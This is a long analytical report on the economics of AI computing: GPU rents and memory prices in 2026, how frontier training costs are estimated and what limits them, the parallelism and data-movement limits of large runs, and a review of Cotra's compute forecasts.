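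Some differences between reported rents are too large for these factors to explain. Parekh gives a going rate of $6.53 an hour for the H200 in late November, well over twice what completed H100 rentals cost a month earlier. Yet the two chips have the same arithmetic speed, and Nebius charges only 20% more for the H200, so the two indexes must be sampling quite different customers. Growth rates are therefore most reliable when calculated from a single index, and the level of rents in late 2026 is uncertain by a factor of about two.

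Prices for using AI models can't replace GPU rents as a measure of the price of computing. Phillips (2026) found in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices fell during 2026 while GPU rents rose. He attributes the fall to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. A company can cut its token prices by accepting a smaller profit or using a smaller model, and neither makes an hour on a GPU cheaper.

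### Scarcity and margins

Customers bid up the rent on an H100 by 65 cents an hour between October and March because demand had grown much faster than providers could add machines. Higher costs cannot explain the rise, since owners had bought these machines long before and each uses about 7 cents of electricity an hour at the price assumed earlier.

SemiAnalysis attributes the demand to AI agents, image and video generation, and open models. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in one quarter. Supply could not grow quickly, because a new cluster needs chips, memory, a building and a power connection. By March, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before late summer. When Nebius auctioned some of its Blackwell capacity, buyers paid 15% to 20% more than its highest listed price, according to an investor whom 赵 quotes.

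Scarcity also affects what chip designers can charge. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon spent $52 billion on components for AI chips in 2025. Buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips that year, by the quarterly figures in its sales-weighted study. The totals do not match perfectly, since the sales figures include Chinese chips and some components go into chips that are sold later. But components evidently made up only about a quarter of the price:

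52 ÷ 196 ≈ 27%

The other three-quarters went to research, software, testing and, above all, profit. Components probably made up an even smaller share of NVIDIA's prices, because the total counts Google's and Amazon's chips at close to cost. AI chip prices could therefore fall a long way without any advance in manufacturing if competition forced NVIDIA to accept a smaller margin. They could also stay high for years while manufacturing improved.

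### Memory

High-bandwidth memory rose from 52% of the component costs of AI accelerators at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. The range for the later figure is 60% to 67% if only the cost of memory is uncertain, and 54% to 73% if the other costs are also wrong, in the opposite direction. These shares exclude the host processors, network and building.

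Much of this increase came from larger quantities of memory. The B300 carries 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, about twice as much as the H200, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. Memory accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase in component spending in 2025. Designers add memory because, as the datasheets show, arithmetic speed has grown faster than the ability of memory to supply data.

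The price of memory also rose in 2026. SemiAnalysis expected first-quarter contract prices for two common kinds of ordinary memory to be four and five times what they were a year earlier. Manufacturers make ordinary memory and the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips on the same sort of silicon wafer, so a shortage of one spreads to the other. A gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes about four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so each additional AI chip leaves less memory for phones, laptops and servers.

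How much a rise in memory prices adds to the price of a chip depends on how the seller sets its prices. At the end of 2025, production costs were about 27% of what buyers paid, and memory was about 63% of those costs, or 17% of the price. If memory doubled in price and NVIDIA passed on only the extra cost, chips would cost 17% more. If NVIDIA kept its profit at the same percentage of the price, they would cost 63% more. Server manufacturers were closer to the second case in early 2026. SemiAnalysis reports that they raised prices by much more than their costs had risen, and that some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new clusters, which made the rental shortage worse.

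### Wafers and the cost of a transistor

Logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, account for about 13% of component costs, and so for 3% to 4% of the price of an AI chip. If chip factories doubled the price of these dies and NVIDIA passed on only that increase, its customers would pay about 4% more. A wafer shortage does more harm than a higher wafer price, because it limits how many chips anyone can make.

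This puts an old dispute about Moore's law in proportion. People in the industry disagree about whether transistors are still getting cheaper:

cost per transistor = price of a wafer ÷ (working chips per wafer × transistors per chip)

If a new generation fits 60% more transistors on a wafer, but the wafer costs 60% more, each transistor costs the same as before. Jensen Huang of NVIDIA argued in 2022 that wafers had become so expensive that buyers should no longer expect chips to get cheaper. But Flamm calculated from Intel's projections that the cost per transistor was still falling by just under 10% a year after Intel's delays. The two claims are hard to reconcile because Intel was describing its own factories, while NVIDIA buys from TSMC, which negotiates its prices in private. Huang also had an interest in defending the high prices of NVIDIA's new graphics cards.

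Who is right makes little difference to the price of AI computing in 2026. Even if transistors became 10% cheaper every year, the direct saving would be well under 1% of a chip's price. The dispute would become important only in the long run, if memory prices and profit margins fell. Silicon would then make up more of the price, and its cost would limit how cheap computing could become.

### System prices for 2027

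NVIDIA has told large customers to expect higher prices on servers that ship from early 2027, both for Blackwell and for the next generation, Rubin. Bloomberg reported increases of more than 15%, and The Information about 17%, according to Narahari (2026), in *Blackwell & Vera Rubin GPU Price Increase 2027*, an article for the GPU rental marketplace Akash. Both reports attribute the increases to memory. They are based on unnamed sources and messages to customers, and NVIDIA has not published a price list to check them against.

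A 17% increase in server costs would raise rents by less than 17%, because providers also pay for buildings, power and staff. Servers account for 60% of the cost of owning a large AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so the total cost would rise by about 10%.

Narahari cites Morgan Stanley estimates from May 2026 that put a GB300 rack at $3.99 million and its Rubin successor, the VR200, at $7.80 million. Both hold 72 GPUs. The cost of memory outside the GPUs rose from roughly $374,000 to $2 million, which accounts for about $1.6 million of the difference. The GPUs themselves account for about another $1.5 million.

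NVIDIA lists two 4-bit speeds for the Rubin rack, a higher one for inference and a lower one for training. The table compares both with the GB300 rack's speed without sparsity.

| | GB300 rack | VR200 rack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated price, million dollars | 3.99 | 7.80 | 1.95 |
| 4-bit training speed, FLOP/s | 1.1 × 10^18 | 2.5 × 10^18 | 2.3 |
| 4-bit training speed per dollar | 2.7 × 10^11 | 3.2 × 10^11 | 1.2 |
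| 4-bit inference speed, FLOP/s | 1.1 × 10^18 | 3.6 × 10^18 | 3.3 |
| 4-bit inference speed per dollar | 2.7 × 10^11 | 4.6 × 10^11 | 1.7 |

The new rack gives about 20% more peak speed per dollar for training models in 4-bit arithmetic and about 70% more for running finished models. It gives half as much high-bandwidth memory per dollar, because each GPU still carries 288 gigabytes.

If the 17% increase comes on top of Morgan Stanley's estimate, a Rubin rack would cost $9.1 million in 2027 and offer the same 4-bit training speed per dollar as a GB300 rack at its 2026 price. The estimate may already include part of the increase, and customers who buy some of the memory directly could reduce the original price to about $6.7 million. Even so, new generations have rarely improved training speed per dollar by so little.

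### A shortage or a lasting break?

One interpretation is that a temporary shortage in 2026 interrupted a long decline in prices. The physics of chips did not change between October 2025 and March 2026. H100 rents were also high during the shortage of 2023 and 2024, then fell by about 21% a year until October 2025. Sellers can cut margins, memory makers can build factories, and new clusters can relieve the shortage of machines.

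More supply is coming. 凤凰网 lists more than 600 megawatts of capacity from NVIDIA and its partners, mostly on one- to three-year contracts, and about 300 megawatts that foreign customers have to give up under new American export rules. At SemiAnalysis' figure of about 24,000 GB300s per 50 megawatts, 600 megawatts would be enough for almost 300,000 GPUs. SpaceX is building another 3 gigawatts and plans to offer capacity on short contracts. According to Parekh, JPMorgan forecast in June that AI chip shipments would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

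Demand may be weakening too. Phillips quotes Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, who says the businesses that use AI most are slowing their spending fastest, because cheap models now do much of the work.

The case for a lasting break is that demand may keep outgrowing supply. The same forecast's 43% increase in chip shipments is large, but Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year. 赵 reports that Nebius customers have already reserved capacity for early 2028. Memory may also stay scarce, because the research firm TrendForce expects server memory prices to keep rising through the second half of 2027.

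October 2025, when rents were lowest, may also be a misleading starting point. Spread over four years, an H100's purchase price alone comes to 86 cents an hour. If servers are 60% of the full cost, the total is at least $1.43 an hour, before counting the rest of the server, idle hours or any profit. At a rent of $1.70, many providers were probably earning very little. They were competing hard to fill their machines before Blackwell arrived, and rents would have had to recover somewhat even without a shortage.

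The evidence that a temporary shortage is the cause is stronger for high rents than for the slow growth in speed per dollar. The rent on an old chip rose by more than a third in five months while its costs stayed the same, and rents began to fall as soon as buyers could see new capacity coming. But 16-bit speed per dollar of launch price grew by only about 7% a year between the H100 and the B300, and most of that period came before the shortage. An end to the shortage would therefore bring a one-time drop in rents, but would not restore growth of 40% or 50% a year for anyone who can't use shorter number formats.

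The two readings lead to very different budgets for anyone planning a training run now. If one-year H100 rents returned to their earlier path, they would be about $1 an hour at the end of 2027, and a dollar would buy 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP. If rents stayed at their October 2026 level of $2.74, a dollar would buy 5.2 × 10^17 FLOP, and the same training run would cost 2.7 times as much.

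## Accounts of training runs: how much came from cheaper chips

Most of the growth in training compute since 2020 came from developers spending more money on each run. Cheaper computation accounts for roughly a quarter of it. The estimate rests on a simple identity:

training compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in compute for frontier language models, the largest of their time, at fivefold a year since 2020. The cost of training them grew 3.5-fold a year. The rest has to come from each dollar buying more:

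5 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 1.43

On a logarithmic scale, which makes the factors' shares add up to the whole, spending accounts for ln 3.5 ÷ ln 5, or 78%, of the growth in training compute. Training compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. This split implies that developers came to spend about 1,300 times as much on a run and that each dollar bought about eight times as much compute. The two factors are not independent, though, because developers might never have increased spending that much if a dollar still bought only as much compute as it did in 2020.

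Larger clusters and longer runs both count as spending, because both use more chip-hours. The remaining factor of 1.43 covers everything else: faster chips for the price, cheaper servers and networks, higher utilisation, shorter number formats and changes in sellers' profit margins. It is close to the growth in 16-bit speed per dollar of NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs (41% a year) and to the sales-weighted figure since 2023 (49%). But the match could easily be luck, because the 41% includes the jump to tensor cores, which came before 2020. Epoch AI also gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold for compute growth, so even if the cost figure were exact, the remaining factor could be anything from 1.14 to 1.71.

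### How researchers estimate the cost of a run

Developers rarely publish what a run cost, so researchers reconstruct it. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, did so for models that were among the ten most compute-intensive when they came out. Their preferred method amortises the hardware, which means charging a run only for the value that the hardware loses while the run lasts. They assume a loss of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or 28%, because newer chips offered more FP32 speed per dollar at about that pace. Since 0.14 × ln 10 ≈ 0.32:

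hardware cost ≈ value at the start × 0.32 × years of use

The value includes the rest of the server, which multiplies the chip's price by about 1.64, and the network between servers, which multiplies the result by 1.23. A $30,000 GPU therefore comes with about $30,000 of other equipment. Electricity is added separately. On average, chips made up 44% of the total cost, other server parts 29%, the network 17% and energy 9%.

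A large cluster shows how the method works. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, estimate that xAI's Colossus had 200,000 GPUs in March 2025, cost $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts. A 100-day run on the whole machine, when new, would cost:

hardware: $7 billion × 0.32 × 100/365 ≈ $610 million

electricity: 300,000 kW × 2,400 hours × $0.10 ≈ $72 million

At 40% utilisation the run would perform about 6.8 × 10^26 FLOP, or 10^18 FLOP per dollar.

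The other method multiplies the chip-hours by a cloud rental price. Rents include the provider's other costs and its profit, and the results are on average about twice those of the first method. Many frontier developers own their chips or have private deals, so public rents probably overstate what they pay. The two methods give similar growth in costs since 2016, at 2.4-fold a year for the first (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9) and 2.5-fold for the second (2.1 to 3.1). But both start from estimates of the same chip-hours, so their agreement is little evidence that those estimates are right.

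Prices are most uncertain for Google's TPUs, which Google does not sell. For the TPU v4, Cottier and colleagues estimated a manufacturing cost of $2,203 and a price of $12,119 for an equivalent GPU, and used a value in between, $5,176. Leaving out models trained on TPUs raises their estimate of cost growth from 2.4-fold to 3.0-fold a year.

The assumption about lost value also fits later rents poorly. For a $30,000 H100 and its share of the server and network, the formula gives an amortised cost of about 85 cents an hour in October 2025, half the hourly rent of $1.70 on a one-year contract. By March 2026 the amortised cost had fallen to 72 cents, but the rent had risen to $2.35. A company that trained a model on its own H100s that month gave up rental income worth over three times the amortised cost.

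Neither method measures how much money a developer needs up front. GPT-4's final run cost about $40 million in amortised hardware and energy, but the hardware would have cost $800 million to buy. Both methods also leave out failed attempts, experiments, training data and staff. When Cottier and colleagues added experiments and staff for four models, research staff's pay, including shares in the company, made up between 29% and 49% of the total.

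### The latest cost estimates

Epoch AI has continued the series of amortised costs. The table shows some of its entries and the FLOP per dollar they imply.

| Model | Published | Training compute, FLOP | Cost, million 2023 dollars | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 2 | 1.6 × 10^17 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 40 | 5.3 × 10^17 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 30 | 1.7 × 10^18 |
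| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 50 | 7.6 × 10^17 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 500 | 1.0 × 10^18 |

Grok 4 is the latest and most expensive run on the list. Gemini looks cheap partly because Google trained it on TPUs, which the method prices well below comparable GPUs. Between GPT-3 and Grok 4, compute grew 4.2-fold a year, while cost grew 2.9-fold and FLOP per dollar grew 1.44-fold. Spending therefore accounts for 75% of the growth in compute, close to the 78% from the headline trends. Two models are a weak basis for a trend, and their compute is itself uncertain. Epoch AI considers its best estimates accurate to within a factor of 3 and its most speculative ones only to within a factor of 30.

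Epoch AI also publishes two different growth rates for cost, and spending is the larger factor in the growth of compute under both. The page with these entries still gives 2.4-fold a year, while Epoch gives no method or interval for its newer figure of 3.5-fold. If the lower rate were right for the whole period since 2020, spending would account for only 54% of the growth in compute, and FLOP per dollar would have had to double every year. No hardware series since 2020 shows growth close to that, so the lower rate probably understates recent cost growth.

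For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster than about the compute. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale give a cost of about $390 million. The low ends give $130 million, and the high ends give $1.2 billion.

The final training run accounts for a small part of what developers spend on computing. OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of it went to the final runs of released models, and the rest to experiments, synthetic data and other research. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI, even though OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose to about $9 billion in 2025.

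Total spending kept growing in 2026. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Accounts of past runs can show that money drove the growth in training compute, but not that the funding will continue. Anthropic told investors that it needs "significant" revenue growth to meet its obligations, according to *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

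### Larger clusters and longer runs

Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. They fitted trends to the 57 that were among the world's ten fastest when they began operating.

| Leading AI supercomputers | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit performance | 2.5-fold | 2.4 to 2.7 |
| Number of chips | 1.6-fold | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| Speed per chip | 1.6-fold | 1.5 to 1.7 |
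| Hardware cost, 2025 dollars | 1.9-fold | 1.8 to 2.1 |
| Power | 2.0-fold | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| 16-bit performance per watt | 1.34-fold | 1.25 to 1.43 |

Faster chips supplied half of the growth in performance, but higher costs per chip offset much of that gain. Cost grew faster than the number of chips, so the hardware cost per chip, including the server and network, rose by about 19% a year (1.9 ÷ 1.6). Performance per dollar grew 1.32-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.9).

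Cheaper hardware and better utilisation together help to explain the 1.43 left over at the start. Epoch AI found that utilisation rose about 1.1-fold a year, though the estimate uses only 22 models and its interval includes no growth. Multiplying this by the yearly growth in computing power per dollar gives 1.45. On these numbers, cheaper hardware contributed about 17% of the fivefold growth in training compute, and better utilisation about 6%.

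The 1.32 figure is less certain than its two inputs make it seem. Colossus had 57 times the 16-bit speed of Summit, the American government machine that led in 2019, and cost about 35 times as much, so speed per dollar rose only about 1.6-fold in six years. Summit may have been unusually cheap, since public projects often get discounts. Pilz and colleagues think their cost figures are within a factor of three of the truth 90% of the time. Their dataset also covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, though it includes about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs.

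Power demand doubled each year because performance grew much faster than energy efficiency. Summit needed 13 megawatts. Colossus needed 300 megawatts, or about 1.5 kilowatts per GPU, which is twice the chip's rated power. The largest AI data centres now need close to a gigawatt, according to Epoch AI. A company that can pay for a million chips may still have to wait for a grid connection.

Hardware cost grew more slowly than the cost of training runs, for which Cottier and colleagues found a 2.4-fold growth rate. Pilz and colleagues attribute the gap to longer runs and rising staff costs. Longer runs are a good explanation because they use the same machine for more hours. But staff costs cannot explain the gap, because the 2.4-fold figure covers only hardware and energy.

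Training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, by the estimate of Epoch AI. This can't go on for long. A developer who has to release a model on a given date can start early and train for longer, or start later with better chips and algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, waiting a year makes each hour of training about four times as productive. The value of a run that lasts t years is then proportional to:

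t × 4.05^(−t)

This is highest at t = 1 ÷ ln 4.05 ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. At the current pace, runs will reach that length around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, developers would need more chips at once to sustain the same growth.

### How developers divide a run among chips

Training on more chips at once is harder than training for longer. Each training step processes a batch of text, often millions of tokens, computes how each parameter should change to improve the model's predictions on that text, and updates the parameters. The steps have to run in order, so the chips can divide only the work within a step. Developers combine several ways of dividing this work.

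In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The copies then average their proposed changes before updating the parameters. At every step, each copy receives about two numbers per parameter. For a model with 500 billion parameters, that is about a trillion numbers, or two terabytes in a 16-bit format. Each copy receives the same amount of data even when it has less text to process, so with enough copies the chips spend more time exchanging changes than computing them.

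Tensor parallelism splits each matrix in the model across several chips. Each chip multiplies its piece, and the chips add up their partial results before the next layer can begin. They do this in every layer, on both the forward and the backward pass, which takes far more communication than dividing the training text among them. Developers therefore usually limit tensor parallelism to chips with very fast links, such as the eight GPUs in one server. If they split each matrix by both rows and columns, total traffic grows only with the square root of the number of chips, which makes the method more attractive in very large clusters.

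Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a different set of layers. A group passes its results to the next and sends little other data, but later groups have nothing to do until the first results arrive. Splitting the batch into m smaller pieces shortens the wait. With p groups, the share of time lost is:

(p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + m)

With 8 groups, the chips are idle 47% of the time if there are 8 pieces and 18% if there are 32. Newer schedules can remove nearly all the idle time by postponing calculations that no other group is waiting for. But smaller pieces also mean smaller matrices, so a GPU spends more of its time fetching parameters from memory.

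Some models contain many "experts", and each token uses only one or a few of them. Developers can put these experts on different chips as well. Combining types of parallelism multiplies the number of chips. Falcon-180B, a 2023 model, combined 8-way tensor parallelism with 512 groups from data and pipeline parallelism, for a total of 4,096 GPUs.

A larger batch would give every chip more to do, but it stops being useful at some point. The average change over a small batch is a noisy guide to the best direction, and more text makes it more accurate. In a common approximation, the improvement from one step is:

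improvement = maximum improvement ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

At the critical batch size, a training step achieves half the maximum possible improvement. Doubling the batch from there doubles the work per step but raises the improvement only to two-thirds of the maximum, a gain of a third. Beyond the critical size, adding chips speeds up training little, even if all of them are in use. The steps that must still run in sequence set a minimum time for the run, in line with Amdahl's law.

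### Where data movement limits a run

In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) estimated how large a three-month run could be before these costs became serious. They simulated clusters of H100s in servers of eight and searched for the fastest combination of parallelism methods. They considered a run too large to train efficiently when utilisation fell below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. The limit was about 2 × 10^28 FLOP for dense models and about 7 × 10^28 FLOP for mixture-of-experts models. The lower figure is 40 times Grok 4's training compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, developers would reach it in late 2027.

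Beyond that point, extra chips still help, but each adds less. A harder limit comes from latency, the minimum delay of each operation however little work it involves. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 microseconds for a matrix multiplication and the communication that goes with it. A model with 100 blocks of layers needs 400 such operations in sequence per step, two per block in each direction:

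time per step: 400 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds

steps in 90 days: 7.8 million seconds ÷ 0.0036 ≈ 2.2 billion

text processed, at 4 million tokens per step: 8.6 × 10^15 tokens

A common rule from scaling research calls for 20 tokens per parameter, so about 8.6 × 10^15 tokens are enough to train a model with 4.3 × 10^14 parameters. At six operations per parameter per token, the run takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Adding chips could not make a larger run finish in time. In current runs, a single matrix multiplication takes a millisecond or more, so a delay of a few microseconds does not matter yet.

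Hardware improvements could move the point where efficiency falls. The table shows the simulated results for ordinary models.

| Change to the H100 cluster | Largest efficient run, FLOP |
|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10^28 |
| All delays cut tenfold | 1 × 10^29 |
| Links as fast as those inside a server between all GPUs | 4 × 10^29 |
| Both | 5 × 10^31 |

Either improvement alone helps by a factor of 5 to 20, because the other bottleneck soon becomes the limit. Together they help by a factor of 2,500, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call that combination perhaps unrealistically optimistic. NVIDIA has since moved some way in this direction, with racks that use its fastest links to connect 72 GPUs instead of eight.

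Changes to training could raise the latency limit more than better networks could. The limit grows with the square of the batch size and shrinks with the square of the number of layers, so a useful batch ten times as large would raise it a hundredfold. Wider models with fewer layers would also raise it, if they learn as well as deeper ones. The main simulation assumes that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported growth closer to the cube root, which would raise the efficient limit from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Nobody has tested either relationship near this scale, and the uncertainty about batch size is far larger than the effect of any network a manufacturer could build soon.

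The model leaves out chip failures and some of the traffic in real language models, so actual runs should do somewhat worse. Reported utilisation for large runs is typically 40% to 60%, and much of the loss comes from waiting for the network. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 gives 38% to 43% for training the largest model on up to 16,000 H100s. Going from 40% to 100% would be a one-time gain that made computation 2.5 times cheaper, equivalent to about seven months of growth at the recent rate.

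Cost may limit training runs at about the same scale as data movement does. A run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP on H100s, rented at the October 2026 price of $2.74 per GPU-hour and running at 40% utilisation, would cost about $38 billion. Anthropic was then spending roughly that much a year on all its computing.

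## Forecasts: how much training compute will be affordable

If computing power from AI supercomputers keeps getting cheaper at the rate it has since 2019, a fixed budget will buy about 16 times as much training compute in ten years. Other defensible rates give 5 to 60 times as much. Forecasters also have to guess how much developers will spend, which has so far mattered more than hardware. The best-known forecast dates from 2020, so it can be checked against about six years of evidence.

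### Cotra's model

In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy asked when a developer could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution. One half of her model estimates how much compute this would take with 2020 methods. According to a summary by Epoch AI, the estimates run from about 10^28 FLOP, based on the computation a human brain does from birth to age 32, to about 10^41 FLOP, based on the computation done by all nervous systems in evolutionary history.

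The other half forecasts what a developer can afford. Heim (2021), in *Transformative AI and Compute*, breaks it into three factors:

affordable compute = dollars spent on the run × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms

The last factor converts later operations into their 2020 equivalent. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given result, each operation counts double. All three factors grow exponentially at first and then level off.

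For hardware, Cotra started at 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020, assuming a V100 GPU rented at about $1 an hour and running at a third of its peak speed. She projected that FLOP per dollar would double every 2.5 years and level off after a millionfold gain. At a constant doubling rate, that gain would take 50 years.

Cotra's doubling time of 2.5 years was a compromise between the slower progress of 2008 to 2018 and the faster trend before it. She thought the slowdown probably reflected diminishing returns in chipmaking. But the earlier trend had lasted much longer and had survived several changes in the type of hardware, so she did not want to project one slow decade across the rest of the century. A technical adviser also told her that the new A100 GPU improved on the V100 by enough to suggest a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years instead of 3.5.

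As a check, she listed improvements that could plausibly arrive within about 20 years:

| Source of improvement | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
| Chips designed for deep learning | 6 |
| Manufacturers spreading research costs over longer periods | 2 |
| Buyers spreading the purchase price over longer periods | 2 |
| Economies of scale, specialisation and closer optimisation | 2 |
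| All together | 144 |

A 144-fold gain in 20 years is a doubling every 2.8 years. The sixfold gain from chip design was to come from cheaper communication (a factor of 3) and a switch to 8-bit arithmetic (a factor of 2). By her estimate, communication made up 70% to 80% of a GPU's cost. The last three rows of the table rest on the unusual argument that chips would get cheaper if their designs stopped improving, because nobody would have to pay for a new design or replace a working chip every two years.

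After 2040, the forecast depends on technologies such as optical computing, three-dimensional circuits and reversible computing. Cotra trusted the forecast much less for those years. She called her hardware estimates the ones in her report "most likely to be knowably mistaken", because she had not interviewed any hardware experts.

Cotra's spending forecast started with AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft II. Its final training run cost about $1 million, the most of any run in a published paper. Cotra guessed that some unpublished runs had already cost $2 million to $8 million, and she expected a $1 billion run by 2025.

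She based her 2040 estimate on what a large company could raise. Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and such companies might borrow 10% to 50% of their market value for a promising enough project. That would provide hundreds of billions of dollars. Since a whole project might cost 2 to 10 times as much as its final training run, she put the final run at $100 billion. Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years requires spending to double every 2.3 years, which she rounded to two years.

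Spending on one training run would eventually reach a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP, and then grow only as fast as that economy, at about 3% a year. The ceiling was based on the cost of two American megaprojects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo Project cost about 3.6%, spread over its four peak years.

Together, the hardware and spending assumptions give this for 2040:

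$10^11 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar × 2^(20 ÷ 2.5) ≈ 2.6 × 10^30 FLOP

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised the model's 2020 starting point for computing power per dollar almost tenfold. She made three corrections: she replaced an outdated chip (a factor of about 2.5), accounted for large companies paying much less than public rental prices (another 2.5), and updated utilisation from a third to about a half (1.5). She kept the doubling time of 2.5 years. She also thought a $1 billion training run by 2025 was a little less likely after a fall in technology shares.

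### How the hardware and spending assumptions did

The table compares Cotra's forecasts for 2025 with Grok 4, the most expensive run in Epoch AI's cost estimates, in 2020 dollars.

| | 2020 forecast | 2022 revision | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17 | 3.8 × 10^18 | 1.2 × 10^18 |
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion | $1 billion, less likely | about $425 million |
| Training compute, FLOP | 4 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 |

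The original forecast came within 25% of the actual training compute, but partly by luck. It underestimated FLOP per dollar by a factor of about three and overestimated spending by a factor of more than two, so the errors nearly cancelled. The 2022 revision overcorrected and overestimated FLOP per dollar by a factor of about three.

Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, found instead that hardware had already overtaken the revision. That comparison used an estimate for the best-value GPU on the market. Developers also have to pay for servers, networks and the time their chips sit idle, so the cost of real training runs is a better test of what they can afford.

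Cotra's assumed growth rate was more accurate than her starting point. The speed per dollar of leading AI supercomputers grew about 32% a year from 2019 to early 2025, doubling every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed. Between GPT-3 and Grok 4, FLOP per dollar grew faster, at 44% a year. But 16-bit speed per dollar of launch price has grown only about 17% a year since tensor cores arrived in 2017. A doubling time of 2.5 years therefore looks right for a period in which developers could still gain from new kinds of arithmetic.

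The rate she forecast was more accurate than her reasons for it. She expected communication's share of the cost of AI chips to shrink, but memory alone has taken a growing share. Sellers also kept the savings that she expected to reach buyers as designs matured. Shorter number formats did help, as she expected, and have gone below the 8 bits she counted on.

Actual spending on training runs fell between two forecasts. Cotra's forecast was too high at first. She thought a $20 million run likely by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run likely by the end of 2021, but GPT-4 cost about $40 million in early 2023. From 2025 on, her forecast looks too low, because she expected spending to grow only 1.4-fold a year. If it keeps growing 3.5-fold a year, as it has since 2020, a run would cost $100 billion in late 2029, more than ten years earlier than she forecast.

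The forecasters Hadshar compared her with did much worse. In a 2022 tournament, about 30 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, expected the largest training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million. They expected that figure to double only every 8.4 years, which implies about $300 million for the largest run of 2050. Grok 4's training cost passed $300 million in 2025. Many of the superforecasters had applied a modest multiplier to current costs, and some argued that companies were cutting budgets or had spent on large models for status.

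The superforecasters expected hardware's computing power per dollar to double every 4.1 years, close to the recent pace for 16-bit arithmetic. Their question was about the retail price of ordinary computing, so they had no reason to count gains specific to AI. Most of one team had also relied on an outdated Wikipedia article and predicted future prices higher than those already available.

The largest error by far in Cotra's model was in its forecast of algorithmic progress. She assumed that better methods would halve the compute needed for a given result every 2 to 3.5 years. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* estimates that the compute needed falls threefold each year, which is a halving every seven or eight months. Over five years, that is a 243-fold reduction, compared with at most sixfold under her assumption. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*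 (2026) also finds that her forecasts were close on spending and hardware but far off on algorithms.

### A forecast from the size of a transistor

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022) took a different approach in Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*. They asked how fast a GPU could become before its transistors could shrink no further. From data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, they found that two features predict FP32 speed almost as well as all the others combined:

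log₁₀(speed) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size in nanometres)

A core here is one general-purpose arithmetic unit. Process size is the manufacturer's name for a generation of transistors, and it only roughly matches their real dimensions. Doubling the number of cores makes a GPU about 89% faster, and halving the process size makes it about 32% faster. For the H100, which has 16,896 cores and a 4-nanometre process, the formula gives 52 trillion FLOP/s, but the real figure is 67 trillion.

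They then extended both trends until each reached a limit. Transistors cannot shrink much below 0.7 nanometres, which is close to the size of a silicon atom, and most of the limits they considered lay between that and 3 nanometres. Process size had halved every 4.8 years, and at that pace it takes about seven years to go from 4 nanometres to 1.5, a typical limit in their simulations.

After that, designers can still add cores by building each from fewer transistors. Every GPU in the data had at least 600,000 transistors per core, and those used in large AI experiments had at least 2.4 million. The H100 has about 4.7 million. Once designers can't simplify cores any further, the predicted speed stops rising.

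Hobbhahn and Besiroglu ran this calculation a thousand times with different limits. In the median run, transistors stopped shrinking in 2030 and the number of cores stopped growing in 2033. Speed levelled off between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s. In the same year as their forecast, Intel projected 10^15 FLOP/s for around 2030.

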